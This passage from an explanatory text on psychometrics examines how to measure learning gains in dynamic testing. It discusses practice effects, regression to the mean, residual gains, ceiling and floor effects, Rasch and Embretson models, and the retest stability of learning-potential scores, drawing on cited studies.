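Regression to the mean doesn't change a group's average, because the rises among low scorers balance the falls among high scorers, but practice raises it. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, people score about .37 to .42 standard deviations higher when they retake the same ability test, and about .22 to .23 higher when they take an alternate form. These gains are roughly 6 and 3 points on the scale of the running example. Alternate forms reduce the practice effect much less if their items differ only on the surface. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* describes evidence that scores on many tests keep rising until about the third sitting and then level off.

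Test scores can rise considerably even when nobody has set out to teach the test. *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores* (Breit, Scherrer and Preckel, 2021) reports on 114 pupils in the gifted track of a German grammar school who took the same intelligence test twice, six months apart. Their average general intelligence score rose from 116.7 to 125.5. The average rise across all scores was 7.9 points, and the smallest was 5.6, in reasoning. About 30% of the pupils improved by more than measurement error would be likely to produce. If a dynamic tester had given a lesson between the two tests, the tester might have classified these pupils as gainers.

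Regression to the mean can't explain this rise, since it tends to pull high scores down. The pupils stayed in school during the six months and there was no comparison group, so the study can't separate the effects of practice and schooling. IQ scores compare pupils with others their age, which should remove the effect of ordinary schooling but not of an unusually demanding class. Breit and colleagues take 4.5 points in a year as the usual effect of retesting, about half the gain they observed. But practice can raise scores by more than that. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, 203 people took three tests based on the same model of intelligence and gained about 10 IQ points with each retest.

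Breit and colleagues suggest correcting for practice by multiplying the second score's distance from the first test's mean by the correlation between the tests. With a mean of 100 and a correlation of .8, a second score of 120 becomes 116. This removes little of the practice effect, because a group that gained 6 points from practice would still appear to have gained 4.8.

Retesting an untaught group controls for both practice and regression. Suppose practice adds 6 points to every child's score and the lesson adds another 4. The tester selects children who scored below 85 and randomly assigns half of them to the lesson. The taught children's scores will rise by 14.6 points on average, of which 4.6 is regression. The untaught children's scores will rise by 10.6, and the difference of 4 is the effect of the lesson.

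Hendriks, Vogelaar and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample*, used this design with 40 adult psychiatric patients in the Netherlands. The patients solved ten analogies made of geometric shapes in a pretest and ten in a posttest. Between the tests, 14 patients worked through six more with graded hints, 15 worked through the same six without help, and the other 11 did none. The average across all 40 patients rose from 3.65 correct answers to 6.48. The trained group gained 3.57 points, the practice group 2.60 and the control group 2.18, but these gains did not differ significantly (p = .281). Without the comparison groups, the overall rise would have looked like an effect of training.

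About 60% of the trained group's gain would therefore probably have appeared without training or extra practice. The trained patients had also started lowest, at 3.07 against 4.73 in the control group. Assignment was random, so this gap was probably due to chance, and regression to the mean alone would make them gain about a quarter of a point more than the controls.

Based on the published figures, the trained group's advantage over the control group was 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 3.2. The training may have done nothing, or it may have added three points on a ten-point test. Hendriks and colleagues would have needed nearly 80 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of one point. Their main aim was to learn whether the test was practicable, and the results on that were clearer. They lost 22% of the data, and some sittings took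 two and a half hours. Patients who received no help improved by more than two points on average, so these data give little support to the paper's suggestion that individual differences in improvement could be used to sort patients into learners and non-learners.

Even with a large untrained group for comparison, a tester can estimate only how much the lesson adds on average, not how many of Ana's 18 points came from it.

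### Adjusting one child's gain

One way to adjust a single gain is to shrink it towards the average gain:

estimated true gain = reliability × observed gain + (1 − reliability) × average gain

A third child, Carla, scores 105 before the lesson and 103 after it. The reliability of the gain is .33 and the average gain is 10, so her estimated true gain is .33 × (−2) + .67 × 10 = 6 points. The estimate is positive even though her score fell, because one child's gain contains so much error that the group's average is a better guide to her true gain.

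Across many children, shrunken gains are closer to the truth than raw ones, but they are biased for a particular child, as Maassen emphasises in *The Reliability-Weighted Measure of Individual Change as an Indicator of Reliable Change*. A child whose true gain is 0 will get an estimate of about 7 on average, and one whose true gain is 25 will get about 15. Learning-potential testers are looking for the second child, but shrinking makes that child's gain look closer to average. Shrinking doesn't improve the ranking either, because it moves every child's gain towards 10 in the same proportion.

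Maassen was criticising a 1993 proposal by Hageman and Arrindell to apply the usual 1.96 threshold for reliable change to shrunken gains. If the gain has a reliability of .5 and the average gain is twice the threshold, their method classes a person as reliably improved even when that person's score has not changed.

Lord's method, which cut Ana's gain from 18 points to 12.7, estimates the true pretest and posttest scores separately, using both observed scores each time. The posttest helps to estimate the true pretest score because, as Cronbach and Furby explain, among children with the same pretest score, those who do better on the posttest tend to have had higher true scores from the start. Ana's pretest alone gives an estimate of 84 for her true pretest score. She then did 2 points better than predicted on the posttest, which raises the estimate to 84.5. The same method puts her true posttest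 score at 97.2, which is 12.7 points higher. Simple shrinking gives the same answer here because the two tests are equally reliable and their scores are equally spread out. Lord's method would also account for a difference in reliability between the tests.

These estimates are meant to describe individuals. Cronbach and Furby warn that correlating them with another variable, such as grades, does not give the true gains' correlation with that variable.

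Residual gain instead removes the part of the posttest that the pretest predicts. It subtracts b times the pretest from the posttest, with b chosen so that the result has no covariance with the pretest. In the running example, this requires 157.5 − b × 225 = 0, so b is .7, the slope used to calculate Ana's predicted posttest of 96 and her residual gain of 2.

Of her 18 points, 10 are the group's average gain, 4 are expected from regression to the mean, 2 come from the real tendency of low starters to gain more, and the last 2 are her residual gain. Cronbach and Furby object to calling the residual gain a corrected gain, because the part subtracted usually includes some real change.

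Residual gain also favours able children. Suppose again that every child gains the same amount, and that two children score 80 on the pretest, one with a true score of 76 and the other 88. The second child will probably get the higher posttest score, and so the higher residual gain, though both learned the same amount. Across the group, residual gain would correlate at .30 with true ability. Able children tend to get better grades, so residual gain would also predict grades, and a tester could mistake this for evidence that learning potential matters.

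### Lord's paradox

Raw gain and residual gain can also disagree about whole groups. *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) reprints the story Lord used to show this in 1967. A university wants to know whether the food in its dining halls affects men and women differently, so it weighs its students in September and again in June. Individual students have gained or lost weight, but the average and the spread are unchanged within each sex. One statistician concludes that neither sex gained weight on average, so there is no difference to explain. A second, whose calculation is equally correct, compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men gained more.

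The same thing can happen with a learning-potential test. Suppose pupils average 85 at one school and 100 at another, and both schools give a lesson that teaches nothing. The average raw gain is zero at both schools. But if the reliability is .8 within each school, a pupil who scored 90 on the pretest can expect 89 on the posttest at the first school and 92 at the second. Adjusting for the pretest therefore puts the second school 3 points ahead, although nobody learned anything. This bias would work against the poorer children these tests were designed to help.

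Raw gain gives the right answer here because the whole disagreement comes from error in the pretest. Cronbach and Furby describe correcting for this by estimating each pupil's true pretest score within that pupil's own school before adjusting. The estimates are then 89 and 92, and the 3-point difference disappears. But they call the method a palliative, since the schools may differ in other ways that affect learning.

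The weight changes in Lord's example were real, so correcting for measurement error would not resolve it. Pearl argues that Lord's two statisticians were answering different questions. The first estimated the total effect of sex on weight gain, which was zero, and the second estimated the part of the effect that does not run through starting weight. In a later version of the example, students choose between two dining halls with different diets, and heavier students tend to choose one of them. Pearl says that in this version the second statistician is right and the first is wrong, provided that no unmeasured factor affects both the choice of hall and later weight.

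Lord (1962), in *Elementary Models for Measuring Change*, had recommended holding initial weight constant when looking for causes of weight gain. By 1967 he thought no statistical procedure could be relied on to allow for uncontrolled preexisting differences. Senn (2022), in *Lauding Lord*, returns to the study's design and points out that measuring a diet's effect requires some sort of control.

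The two schools could each give the lesson to half their pupils, chosen at random. Comparing taught with untaught pupils within each school would then show how much the lesson added there, whether the tester used raw or residual gains. But a 4-point effect at both schools would mean that their pupils had learned equal amounts only if a point represented the same amount of learning at a score of 85 as at 100.

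## Ceilings, floors and points that are not worth the same

Suppose the puzzle test had a maximum score of 120 instead of 140. Ben, who went from 120 to 128, would score 120 both times. This ceiling effect would hide his gain of 8. He would have learned just as much, but the test would have no puzzles hard enough to show it.

The next table follows four other children who each gain exactly 10 points, leaving measurement error aside.

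| Pretest | Posttest with no upper limit | Posttest with a limit of 120 | Gain on the limited test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| 112 | 122 | 120 | 8 |
| 118 | 128 | 120 | 2 |

In the whole group, about one child in eleven would reach the limit on the pretest and one in four on the posttest. The average gain would shrink from 10 points to 8.4, and the standard deviation of the posttest from 15 to about 12. The correlation between pretest and gain would change from −.39 to about −.56. A tester who overlooked the limit would conclude that the lesson brings weak and strong pupils closer together.

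Scores in Embretson's computer course on logic gates narrowed in this way. At the first of eight stages in the simpler part of the course, recruits averaged 77% correct, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. By the last stage they averaged 95%, and the standard deviation had halved to 6. Embretson thinks the recruits had mastered what separated them at the start. That is plausible, but nobody can score above 100%, so the figures would look the same if some recruits had learned far more than the questions required. Benchmarks for language models have this problem too, once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly.

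A test can also be too hard. Suppose the puzzle test can't register any score below 85, because even its easiest puzzles are beyond the weaker children. These four children also gain exactly 10 points each:

| Pretest on an easier test | Pretest with a floor of 85 | Posttest on an easier test | Posttest with a floor of 85 | Gain with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 0 |
| 80 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 5 |
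| 85 | 85 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 10 |

The first three children have the same score before the lesson, and their gains afterwards are 0, 5 and 10. A tester would probably conclude that they differ in learning potential, when they differ only in how far below the floor they began. Residual gain doesn't correct this, because it compares children who had the same pretest score. The mistake is serious for learning-potential testers, who often work with children who score badly on ordinary tests.

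### Ten points in the middle and ten points near the top

A test with more easy and hard puzzles would remove both limits, but a point might still mean more learning in one part of the scale than in another. Heyns (1976), in *Education, Evaluation, and the Metrics of Learning*, imagines two pupils who take a 60-question test twice. One goes from 50 to 55 and the other from 40 to 50, so the second gains twice as many points. The two gains are equal on a scale standardised on a national sample. In grade equivalents, which express a score as the school grade whose pupils average that score, the first pupil gains 1.3 years and the second 0.8.

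Heyns found the same reversal in real data. White sixth-graders in Atlanta took a vocabulary test in autumn 1971 and a parallel form the following spring. Their average gains, grouped by how many years their mothers had spent at school, were:

| Mother's schooling | Gain in correct answers | Gain in national standard scores | Gain in grade equivalents (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 years | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.53 |
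| 12 years | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.02 |
| 13 years or more | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.19 |

Children of the least educated mothers learned the most words by the first measure and made the least progress by the last measure. The order reversed because grade equivalents give more credit for each extra correct answer as scores rise. A researcher could have used the same test papers to argue either that school narrows social differences or that it widens them.

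Log-odds are a more principled way to stretch the scale. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

| Correct answers | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.73 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 units. A rise from 85% to 95%, also 10 percentage points, is 1.21 units, about three times as much. A pupil who starts at 85% and improves by 0.41 units reaches only 89.5%. If log-odds are the right scale, raw gains understate what pupils who start with high scores learn, even when nobody comes close to the maximum.

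Stretching the scale also magnifies errors, so one lucky guess changes a score far more near the top than in the middle. On a test of 24 equally hard puzzles, going from 12 correct to 13 adds 0.17 to the log-odds, while going from 22 to 23 adds 0.74. A 24th correct answer makes the log-odds infinite, because the odds of a perfect score are 24 to 0.

### The gain ratio near the ceiling

The gain ratio was meant to be fair to strong starters by dividing each child's gain by the room that child had left. A child who falls 40 points short of the maximum and then 20 gets a ratio of .50, and so does one who falls 4 points short and then 2. That is a reasonable idea of equal progress, but the division magnifies chance when little room is left. Here is what happens on the original test, with its maximum of 140, when the second score is 3 points lower or 3 points higher than the first:

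| Pretest | Room to gain | Ratio after a 3-point fall | Ratio after a 3-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | −.05 | .05 |
| 120 | 20 | −.15 | .15 |
| 137 | 3 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A single score on this test typically differs from the true score by about 7 points, so a change of 3 points in either direction is unremarkable. For the child who started at 137, however, the direction of that change determines whether the ratio is the best possible or very poor. Ratios like these are unlikely to agree well from one testing to the next.

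The ratio can't rise above 1, but it has no lower limit. A child who goes from 139 to 129 gets a ratio of −10. If 99 other children each had a ratio of .30, adding this child would lower the group's average to .20. A child with a perfect pretest has no ratio, because the room to gain is zero. Error in the pretest also distorts both parts of the fraction. A lucky pretest makes both the gain and the room to gain too small.

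### Bereiter's three paradoxes

In 1963 the psychologist Carl Bereiter described three "persisting dilemmas" in measuring change, which Embretson calls paradoxes. Two concern problems covered in earlier sections, and the third is the problem of units.

A weak correlation between pretest and posttest makes the gain reliable, but it also suggests that the two tests don't measure the same thing. This is the reliability paradox. Petermann, Hehl and Schneider add, in a chapter on measuring change in clinical psychology (*Veränderungsmessung im Rahmen der klassischen Testtheorie*), that the more closely the second measurement resembles the first, the less need there is for the difference between them.

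The starting-level paradox is the spurious negative correlation between a gain and the score it started from.

Bereiter called the units paradox the "physicalism-subjectivism dilemma". A tester can count correct answers exactly, but has to make a psychological judgement about whether equal counts represent equal change. Petermann and colleagues imagine an experienced therapist who is sent the most difficult patients. These patients start with more severe symptoms, so they have more room to improve, and the therapist's results look better than a beginner's. The difference in points is real, but a large improvement in a severe case and a small one in a mild case may not be amounts of the same thing.

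Better units wouldn't entirely solve this problem, because equal gains can mean different things even when the units are equal. Kissane, in *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change*, gives the example of a five-week-old baby and a five-year-old who each gain five pounds in the same time.

### Putting people and puzzles on one scale

Kissane's remedy for unequal units is item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict how likely a particular person is to answer a particular question correctly. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. It has one number for each person, the ability, and one for each question, the difficulty:

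log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

With θ for ability and b for difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A child whose ability equals the difficulty of a puzzle has a 50% chance of solving it. The next table compares that child, whose ability is 0, with another whose ability is 1:

| Difficulty of the puzzle | Child with ability 0 | Child with ability 1 |
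|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 88% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 (very hard) | 5% | 12% |

The gap between the children is 7 percentage points on the easy puzzle, 23 on the middle one and 7 on the hard one. The gap in log-odds is 1 on all three. This constancy is the main argument for treating a unit of ability as the same size everywhere on the scale.

Other models in the family add more numbers for each question. *Integrating Curriculum-Based Dynamic Assessment in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Navarro, Mourgues-Codern and colleagues, 2018) describes two of these numbers. Discrimination is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and the guessing parameter is the chance that someone who doesn't know the answer gets it right. A Rasch model assumes that discrimination is the same for every question and that nobody succeeds by guessing.

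To use such a model, a tester first gives the questions to many people and estimates each question's difficulty from their answers. A new person's ability estimate is the value that makes that person's right and wrong answers most probable. Two people can take different questions and still get comparable scores. The tester can therefore give harder questions after a lesson than before it, which avoids both the floor and the ceiling. A computer can also choose each question to suit the person's answers so far. Navarro and colleagues built a reading test for Chilean schoolchildren that chooses questions this way and also gives graded hints.

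These models treat a correct answer as a matter of probability, so some answers will change on a retest even if nobody has learned anything. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) calculates that in a group with a true score of 50%, nearly 18% of answers would change from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. A teacher who counted only the questions that pupils newly got right would conclude that they had learned a good deal, even if they had learned nothing.

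The argument for equal units depends on each question keeping the same difficulty for everyone. According to *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), this typically fails when a test draws on more than one ability, or when a question is harder for some students than for others of the same ability. Difficulty can also change over time, for example when an exam question leaks, and testers may detect the leak from the change in the question's estimated difficulty (*Item Response Theory*, 2021). A lesson between two tests could likewise change the puzzles' relative difficulty if it helped with some much more than with others.

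### Embretson's model of learning and change

Embretson (1991), in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*, extended the Rasch model to people who take a test several times with help in between. Performance on the pretest depends on initial ability alone. Each later test adds another number for each person, which she calls a modifiability:

pretest: log-odds = initial ability − difficulty

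first posttest: log-odds = initial ability + first modifiability − difficulty

second posttest: log-odds = initial ability + first modifiability + second modifiability − difficulty

The Air Force recruits in her 1992 study had an average initial ability of −0.16 and average modifiabilities of 0.50 and 0.25. A recruit with those values has a 46% chance of solving a puzzle of difficulty 0, which rises to 58% after the first round of help and 64% after the second. Later models explain more about why people change by different amounts. Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013), for example, describe models for comparing change in students with and without learning disabilities.

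Embretson argues that her model resolves the units paradox, because two people with the same modifiability should have different raw gains if they started at different levels. That is correct to the extent that the model fits, but the choice of log-odds is still partly a convention. We could describe the same answers in odds, and multiply where the model adds. A pupil who goes from 50% to 60% correct and one who goes from 85% to 89.5% have equal gains in log-odds. In odds, the second pupil gains much more, going from 5.7 to 8.5 while the first goes from 1 to 1.5. We can't determine from the data which description measures learning.

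She also argues that the reliability paradox disappears. A low correlation between pretest and posttest no longer suggests a faulty test, because in the model modifiability affects the posttest but not the pretest. The measurement error remains, however. The usual estimate of the first modifiability is the ability estimate from the first posttest minus the one from the pretest. This is a gain score in log-odds, so it contains the errors of both tests.

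We can roughly estimate the minimum size of those errors. In a Rasch model, the standard error of an ability estimate is at least 2 divided by the square root of the number of questions, and it is that low only if the person has an even chance of getting each question right. The recruits answered 28 puzzles on the pretest and 24 on the first posttest, so the standard errors were at least 0.38 and 0.41, and the standard error of the modifiability was at least 0.56. The modifiabilities had a standard deviation of 0.91, so error made up at least 37% of their variance and their reliability was at most about .63.

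Embretson claims only to have partly solved the starting-level paradox. The model removes the part of the negative correlation that comes from ceilings and unequal units, but an error that raises the pretest score still lowers the gain, and vice versa. The recruits' initial ability and first modifiability correlated at .04, which she presents as a sign of reduced bias. However, this sample had little bias to reduce. A calculation from her published figures gives a correlation of about −.04 between the pretest and the ordinary gain, because scores had spread out after the help. The two modifiabilities correlated at −.25. Some of that may be real, since recruits who learned a lot from the first round of help had less left to learn from the second. But error in the first posttest raises one modifiability and lowers the other, which would by itself produce a negative correlation.

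### The 1992 study of Air Force recruits

Embretson tested whether modifiability predicts learning in 582 recruits who had completed about three weeks of basic training. Each form of the cube-folding test had 18 puzzles that required mental folding and 6 that recruits could solve from the position of the markings alone. The pretest had 4 extra puzzles to link the forms. Recruits had up to a minute for each puzzle and chose from four answers.

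After the pretest, the recruits practised on 15 puzzles with the wooden cut-outs and took the first posttest. A short strategy lesson then taught them to line up two sides of the flat shape with the picture of the cube and fold the third side in their heads. After the lesson, they took a second posttest. Their performance improved by 0.55 standard deviations after the cut-outs and by 0.83 after both kinds of help.

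The criterion was the computer course on logic gates. The simple part covered the conditions under which current flows, and the complex part introduced negation. Of the recruits, 298 completed the simple part and 162 the complex part. Embretson used initial ability and the two modifiabilities together to predict their results. Each weight below is how many standard deviations the predicted result changes when that score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The last column is the correlation between the combined prediction and the actual result.

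| Result in the course | Initial ability | First modifiability | Second modifiability | Combined correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple part, accuracy | .29 | .20 | .01 | .35 |
| Complex part, accuracy | .36 | .22 | .03 | .43 |
| Simple part, response time | −.16 | −.14 | −.11 | .21 |
| Complex part, response time | −.17 | −.20 | −.06 | .26 |

The weights for response time are negative because better recruits answered faster. Initial ability and the first modifiability both contributed significantly to all four predictions. Because the two scores were nearly uncorrelated, squaring their weights gives roughly the share of variance each explained. Initial ability explained about 8% of the variance in accuracy on the simple part, and the first modifiability another 4%. On the complex part, they explained about 13% and 5%. These contributions are modest, but the scores came from ten minutes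 of practice with wooden cut-outs and predicted performance in a subject unrelated to folding cubes.

The second modifiability did not contribute significantly to any of the four predictions. Embretson warns against concluding from this that strategy training reveals nothing about people, because the training always came after the cut-outs, which had already produced most of the improvement. Reversing the order for half the recruits could have tested this explanation.

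Embretson left 78 recruits, or 13% of the sample, out of the accuracy analysis because they scored zero or 24 out of 24 on at least one form. The model can't give them a finite ability, for the same reason that the log-odds of 24 out of 24 are infinite. Most of these scores were probably perfect, since someone guessing at random on 24 four-choice puzzles would get them all wrong only about once in a thousand times. If so, the results are least informative about the strongest recruits, whose gains the ceiling had already hidden. The floor was also a problem, because guessing alone would earn about 6 correct answers out of 24, which a Rasch model would treat as evidence of ability.

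Embretson's model also gives each puzzle a single difficulty for all three tests, but in a separate analysis she found that the puzzles that needed no folding became easier relative to the others after each round of help. The weight for this difference grew from .10 on the pretest to .48 and then .64. She takes this as evidence that recruits had learned to use different strategies for the two kinds of puzzle, which supports her view that the help changed how they thought. Because the relative difficulties changed, a recruit's modifiability depended partly on how many puzzles of each kind the test contained.

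The study also cannot separate the effect of the cut-outs from that of ordinary practice, because every recruit received the cut-outs. In an earlier experiment by Embretson, practice alone produced about half as much improvement as the cut-outs did.

### What the model adds to subtraction

Despite its theoretical advantages, the model ranks people much as subtraction does. In Embretson's earlier work, initial ability correlated at .994 with the raw pretest score, and modifiability correlated at .953 with the raw gain. High correlations are expected when everyone answers the same questions. In a Rasch model, people who answer the same number of questions correctly on the same form get the same ability estimate, so harder questions don't earn the extra credit Heyns wanted. The model stretches the scale at both ends without changing the order of scores on each test, which can change how some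 gains rank but leaves most in the same order.

Embretson therefore doesn't expect the model to predict much better than raw scores when everyone takes a fixed test. She expects more from adaptive tests, which could measure very weak and very strong test-takers more precisely. The model makes such tests possible because raw scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. It also gives each person's gain its own standard error, which is larger near the floor and the ceiling. In the running example, the same standard error of 9.5 points applied to everyone.

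It is also unclear from her results whether a separate score for modifiability is needed. In the model, performance on the first posttest reflects the sum of initial ability and the first modifiability, and both helped to predict learning. If the scores were related in the same way among the recruits who took the course, ability on the first posttest alone would have correlated at about .35 with accuracy on the simple part and .41 with accuracy on the complex part. All three scores together correlated at .35 and .43.

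Embretson recognises that a posttest captures both initial ability and modifiability, but prefers to keep them separate because a different criterion might depend more on one than the other. Her data weakly support this. Initial ability had the larger weight for accuracy on both parts of the course, while modifiability had a slightly larger weight for speed on the complex part.

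## Which learning-potential scores hold steady when people are tested again

Embretson scored each recruit once, so her study can't show whether a recruit who benefited a lot from the wooden cut-outs would have done so again a few months later. To find out, a tester has to give the same people the pretest, lesson and posttest twice, and correlate each score from the first round with the same score from the second.

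Testers have mostly chosen their scores without such evidence. *Dynamic testing of learning potential in adults with cognitive impairments* (Boosman, Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies and found eleven different dynamic tests. Researchers had scored these tests using posttest scores, simple differences, gain ratios, residual gains and categories, and the reviewers could not say which methods were most appropriate.

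### A word-list test given twice

The most direct comparison is Fiszdon and Johannesen (2010), *Comparison of computational methods for the evaluation of learning potential in schizophrenia*. They gave 43 people with schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses a word-list test with training in the middle, and repeated the procedure two months later. They calculated several learning-potential scores from the same answers, so any difference in stability between them had to come from the scoring.

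Pretest and posttest scores each correlated at about .7 with scores on the same test when it was repeated. The correlations were lower for the simple gain, the residual gain and a learner category, ranging from .34 to .61, and lowest for the gain ratio, at .105.

It may help to imagine picking two patients at random and noting which of them scores higher in the first round. If scores follow a bell curve, the same patient will also score higher in the second round this often:

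| Retest correlation | Same patient ahead both times |
|---|---|
| .70 (pretest and posttest) | 75% |
| .61 (steadiest of the other scores) | 71% |
| .34 (least steady apart from the gain ratio) | 61% |
| .105 (gain ratio) | 53% |

Random guessing would match the first round 50% of the time, so the gain ratio is nearly useless for ranking these patients. This fits the ratio's tendency to magnify chance differences in scores near the top of the scale.

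Forty-three people is a small sample for comparing correlations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about .5 to .8 for a correlation of .7, and from about −.2 to .4 for the gain ratio. The study shows fairly clearly that the posttest is steadier than the gain ratio, but it can't show that a score with a correlation of .61 is less steady than the posttest.

Overall, gains are still less stable than the scores themselves, as we would expect when one imperfect score is subtracted from another. In the running example, repeating the procedure with parallel tests would give correlations of .80 for the posttest, .42 for the residual gain and .33 for the simple gain. *The Bay Area Verbal Learning Test (BAVLT)* reports the same pattern for another word-list test, which included no training. The number of words people recalled had a retest reliability of .53 on the first attempt and .76 on the third.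 The difference between the two, which the test uses as a learning rate, had a reliability of .28.

Fiszdon and Johannesen also compared the scores with everyday functioning. Most learning-potential scores correlated with it somewhat more strongly than the pretest did, but the correlations were small, and only the posttest's was significantly higher than the pretest's. The pretest was about as stable as the posttest, so stability can't explain the posttest's advantage. The training seems to have changed what the test measured.

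### Card sorting and the learner categories

The dynamic test researchers have used most with adult patients is a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The patient places 64 cards, one at a time, each under one of four sample cards. The cards can match by colour, shape or number, but the examiner says only "right" or "wrong", and the patient has to work out which rule applies. After ten correct cards in a row, the rule changes. In the dynamic version, the examiner then explains the three rules, gives the reason for each "right" or "wrong" during a practice round, and tells the patient when the rule will change. The patient then sorts another 64 cards without help.

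Boosman, Visser-Meily and colleagues (2014), in *Validity of the dynamic Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for assessing learning potential*, gave this test to 104 patients with brain injuries in Dutch rehabilitation centres. It took about half an hour. They also sorted patients into four categories, using cut-offs from earlier work with psychiatric patients:

- High achievers get at least 43 cards right both before and after the training.
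- Strong learners improve by at least 15 cards.
- Poor learners improve by less than that.
- Decliners get at least 15 fewer cards right.

The 15-card threshold is a rule for reliable change. In 28 patients who took the test repeatedly without training, scores had a standard deviation of 12.1, and the first and last scores correlated at .81. This gives a standard error of 5.3 cards for one score and 7.5 for a gain. Multiplying 7.5 by 1.96 gives the threshold of about 15 cards.

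Boosman and colleagues compared these untrained patients with 63 trained patients from the same centre and 30 healthy volunteers who also had the training:

| | Trained patients | Untrained patients | Trained healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pretest | 37 | 37.5 | 46 |
| Median posttest | 51 | 36.5 | 55 |
| Median gain ratio | .5 | .1 | .5 |
| High achievers | 35% | 36% | 60% |
| Strong learners | 43% | 4% | 30% |
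| Poor learners | 22% | 57% | 10% |
| Decliners | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Only one of the 28 untrained patients improved by 15 cards, about as many as measurement error alone would produce, compared with 27 of the 63 trained patients. The patients were not assigned at random, and the trained ones took the test about two weeks later in their stay, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap. So the training works, and practice explains very little of the improvement on this test.

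The training also changed the patients' rank order. Pretest and posttest scores correlated at .50 in the 104 trained patients, compared with .81 in the untrained ones. Hendriks and colleagues found a similar pattern in their psychiatric patients, with correlations of .88 and .80 in the two untrained groups and .61 in the trained group, which had only 14 members. Such reordering should make the gain more reliable. If both card-sorting scores had a reliability of .81 and the same spread, the reliability of the gain would be about .6. This estimate is probably too high, because the .81 comes from a single session and so doesn't reflect day-to-day changes.

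Some of the reordering may also come from posttest scores bunching near the top of the scale. Boosman and colleagues could not make the distribution of these scores normal by transforming them. They reported no ceiling effect, because only 1% of the patients got all 64 cards right, well below their threshold of 15%. But a perfect score takes luck as well as understanding, because even a patient who knows the rule has changed must guess which rule comes next. About 11% of the patients got 58 or more right, which left them little room to show further learning.

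The categories deal with this by putting patients who start with high scores in a separate group, the high achievers. A patient who goes from 46 to 60 and one who goes from 50 to 44 are both in this group, though the first improved a good deal and the second got worse. So for about a third of the patients, the category doesn't show how much they learned.

Cut-offs also make labels unstable. Suppose a patient truly gains 20 cards from the training, and the threshold is 15. With a standard error of 7.5, the observed gain will reach the threshold about three times in four. If the patient could take the whole test twice with no memory of the first time, the two labels would agree a little over 60% of the time. Patients with very large or very small true gains would get more consistent labels.

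A patient's label also depends on the choice of rule. In *On the concordance of three reliable change indexes*, Waldorf, Wiedl and Schöttke (2009) examined this by applying three such rules to the dynamic card-sorting test. The running example shows how two rules can conflict. One requires every child to gain at least 18.6 points, the threshold for reliable change. The other requires a child's posttest score to be 1.96 standard errors, or 17.6 points, above the score predicted from untaught children who started at the same level. Because of regression to the mean, untaught children who start at 80 average 84 on the second test, and those who start at 120 average 116. The second rule therefore requires a gain of 21.6 points from Ana, who starts at 80, but only 13.6 from Ben, who starts at 120. Ana would count as a learner under only the first rule if she gained 20 points, and Ben under only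 the second if he gained 15.

### A noisy score or a changing person

A low retest correlation may mean that each person's capacity to profit from help is fairly constant but the score measures it badly, in which case the test should be longer. Or the score may be accurate enough but the capacity itself changes, for example as an illness improves or motivation fades. In that case, people should be tested shortly before the decision that depends on the result, since even a precise score from last year may be out of date.

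A tester can try to separate these by comparing consistency within a session with consistency between sessions. Noise from trial to trial lowers both, but a change in the person between sessions lowers only the second. Oliveira, Hayiou-Thomas and Henderson (2024), in *Reliability of the serial reaction time task*, report both figures for a different kind of learning test, which involves no teaching. On each of 1,000 trials, a smiley face appears in one of four boxes and the person presses the matching key as fast as possible. The positions seem random, but nine times out of ten they follow a hidden sequence. People gradually become faster on positions that follow the sequence than on those that break it, usually without being able to describe the sequence. The learning score is the difference between the average reaction times for the two kinds of position.

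About 90 students did the task twice, a week apart, with these results:

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reaction times, first week with second | .80 or above |
| Learning score, odd trials with even trials in the same session | .50 to .71 |
| Learning score, first week with second | .08 to .17 |

The ranges cover two ways of calculating the learning score and two choices of which trials to include. Subtraction explains why the learning score is less consistent than the reaction times, but not why it correlates so weakly from one week to the next, because the figures within a session also come from differences. For the simple difference over all trials, the correlation was .55 within the first session, .62 within the second and .14 between them. Correcting the .14 for the noise within each session (.14 divided by the square root of .55 × .62) raises it to only about .24, so the students who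 learned the sequence well one week were mostly not the ones who learned it well the next.

This favours the second reading, at least for this task, though we don't know what changed. It could have been attention or fatigue on the day rather than learning ability. Oliveira and colleagues then tried to make the score more stable by giving 47 other people three sessions. The highest correlation was .60, between the second and third sessions, up from .42 between the first two, but the increase was not significant. The .60 figure also depended on calculating the learning score with a statistical model that uses the whole group's data. With simple differences, no correlation between sessions was higher than .30.

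Their earlier meta-analysis, *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* (Oliveira, Hayiou-Thomas and Henderson, 2023), combined results from 719 people and found an average correlation of .28 between sessions, compared with .63 within a session. Scores were somewhat more stable in this wider literature, but the same gap appeared. They had expected the correlation between sessions to be lower after longer intervals, as it should be if people slowly change, but found no sign of this. This is weak evidence because the intervals did not vary much.

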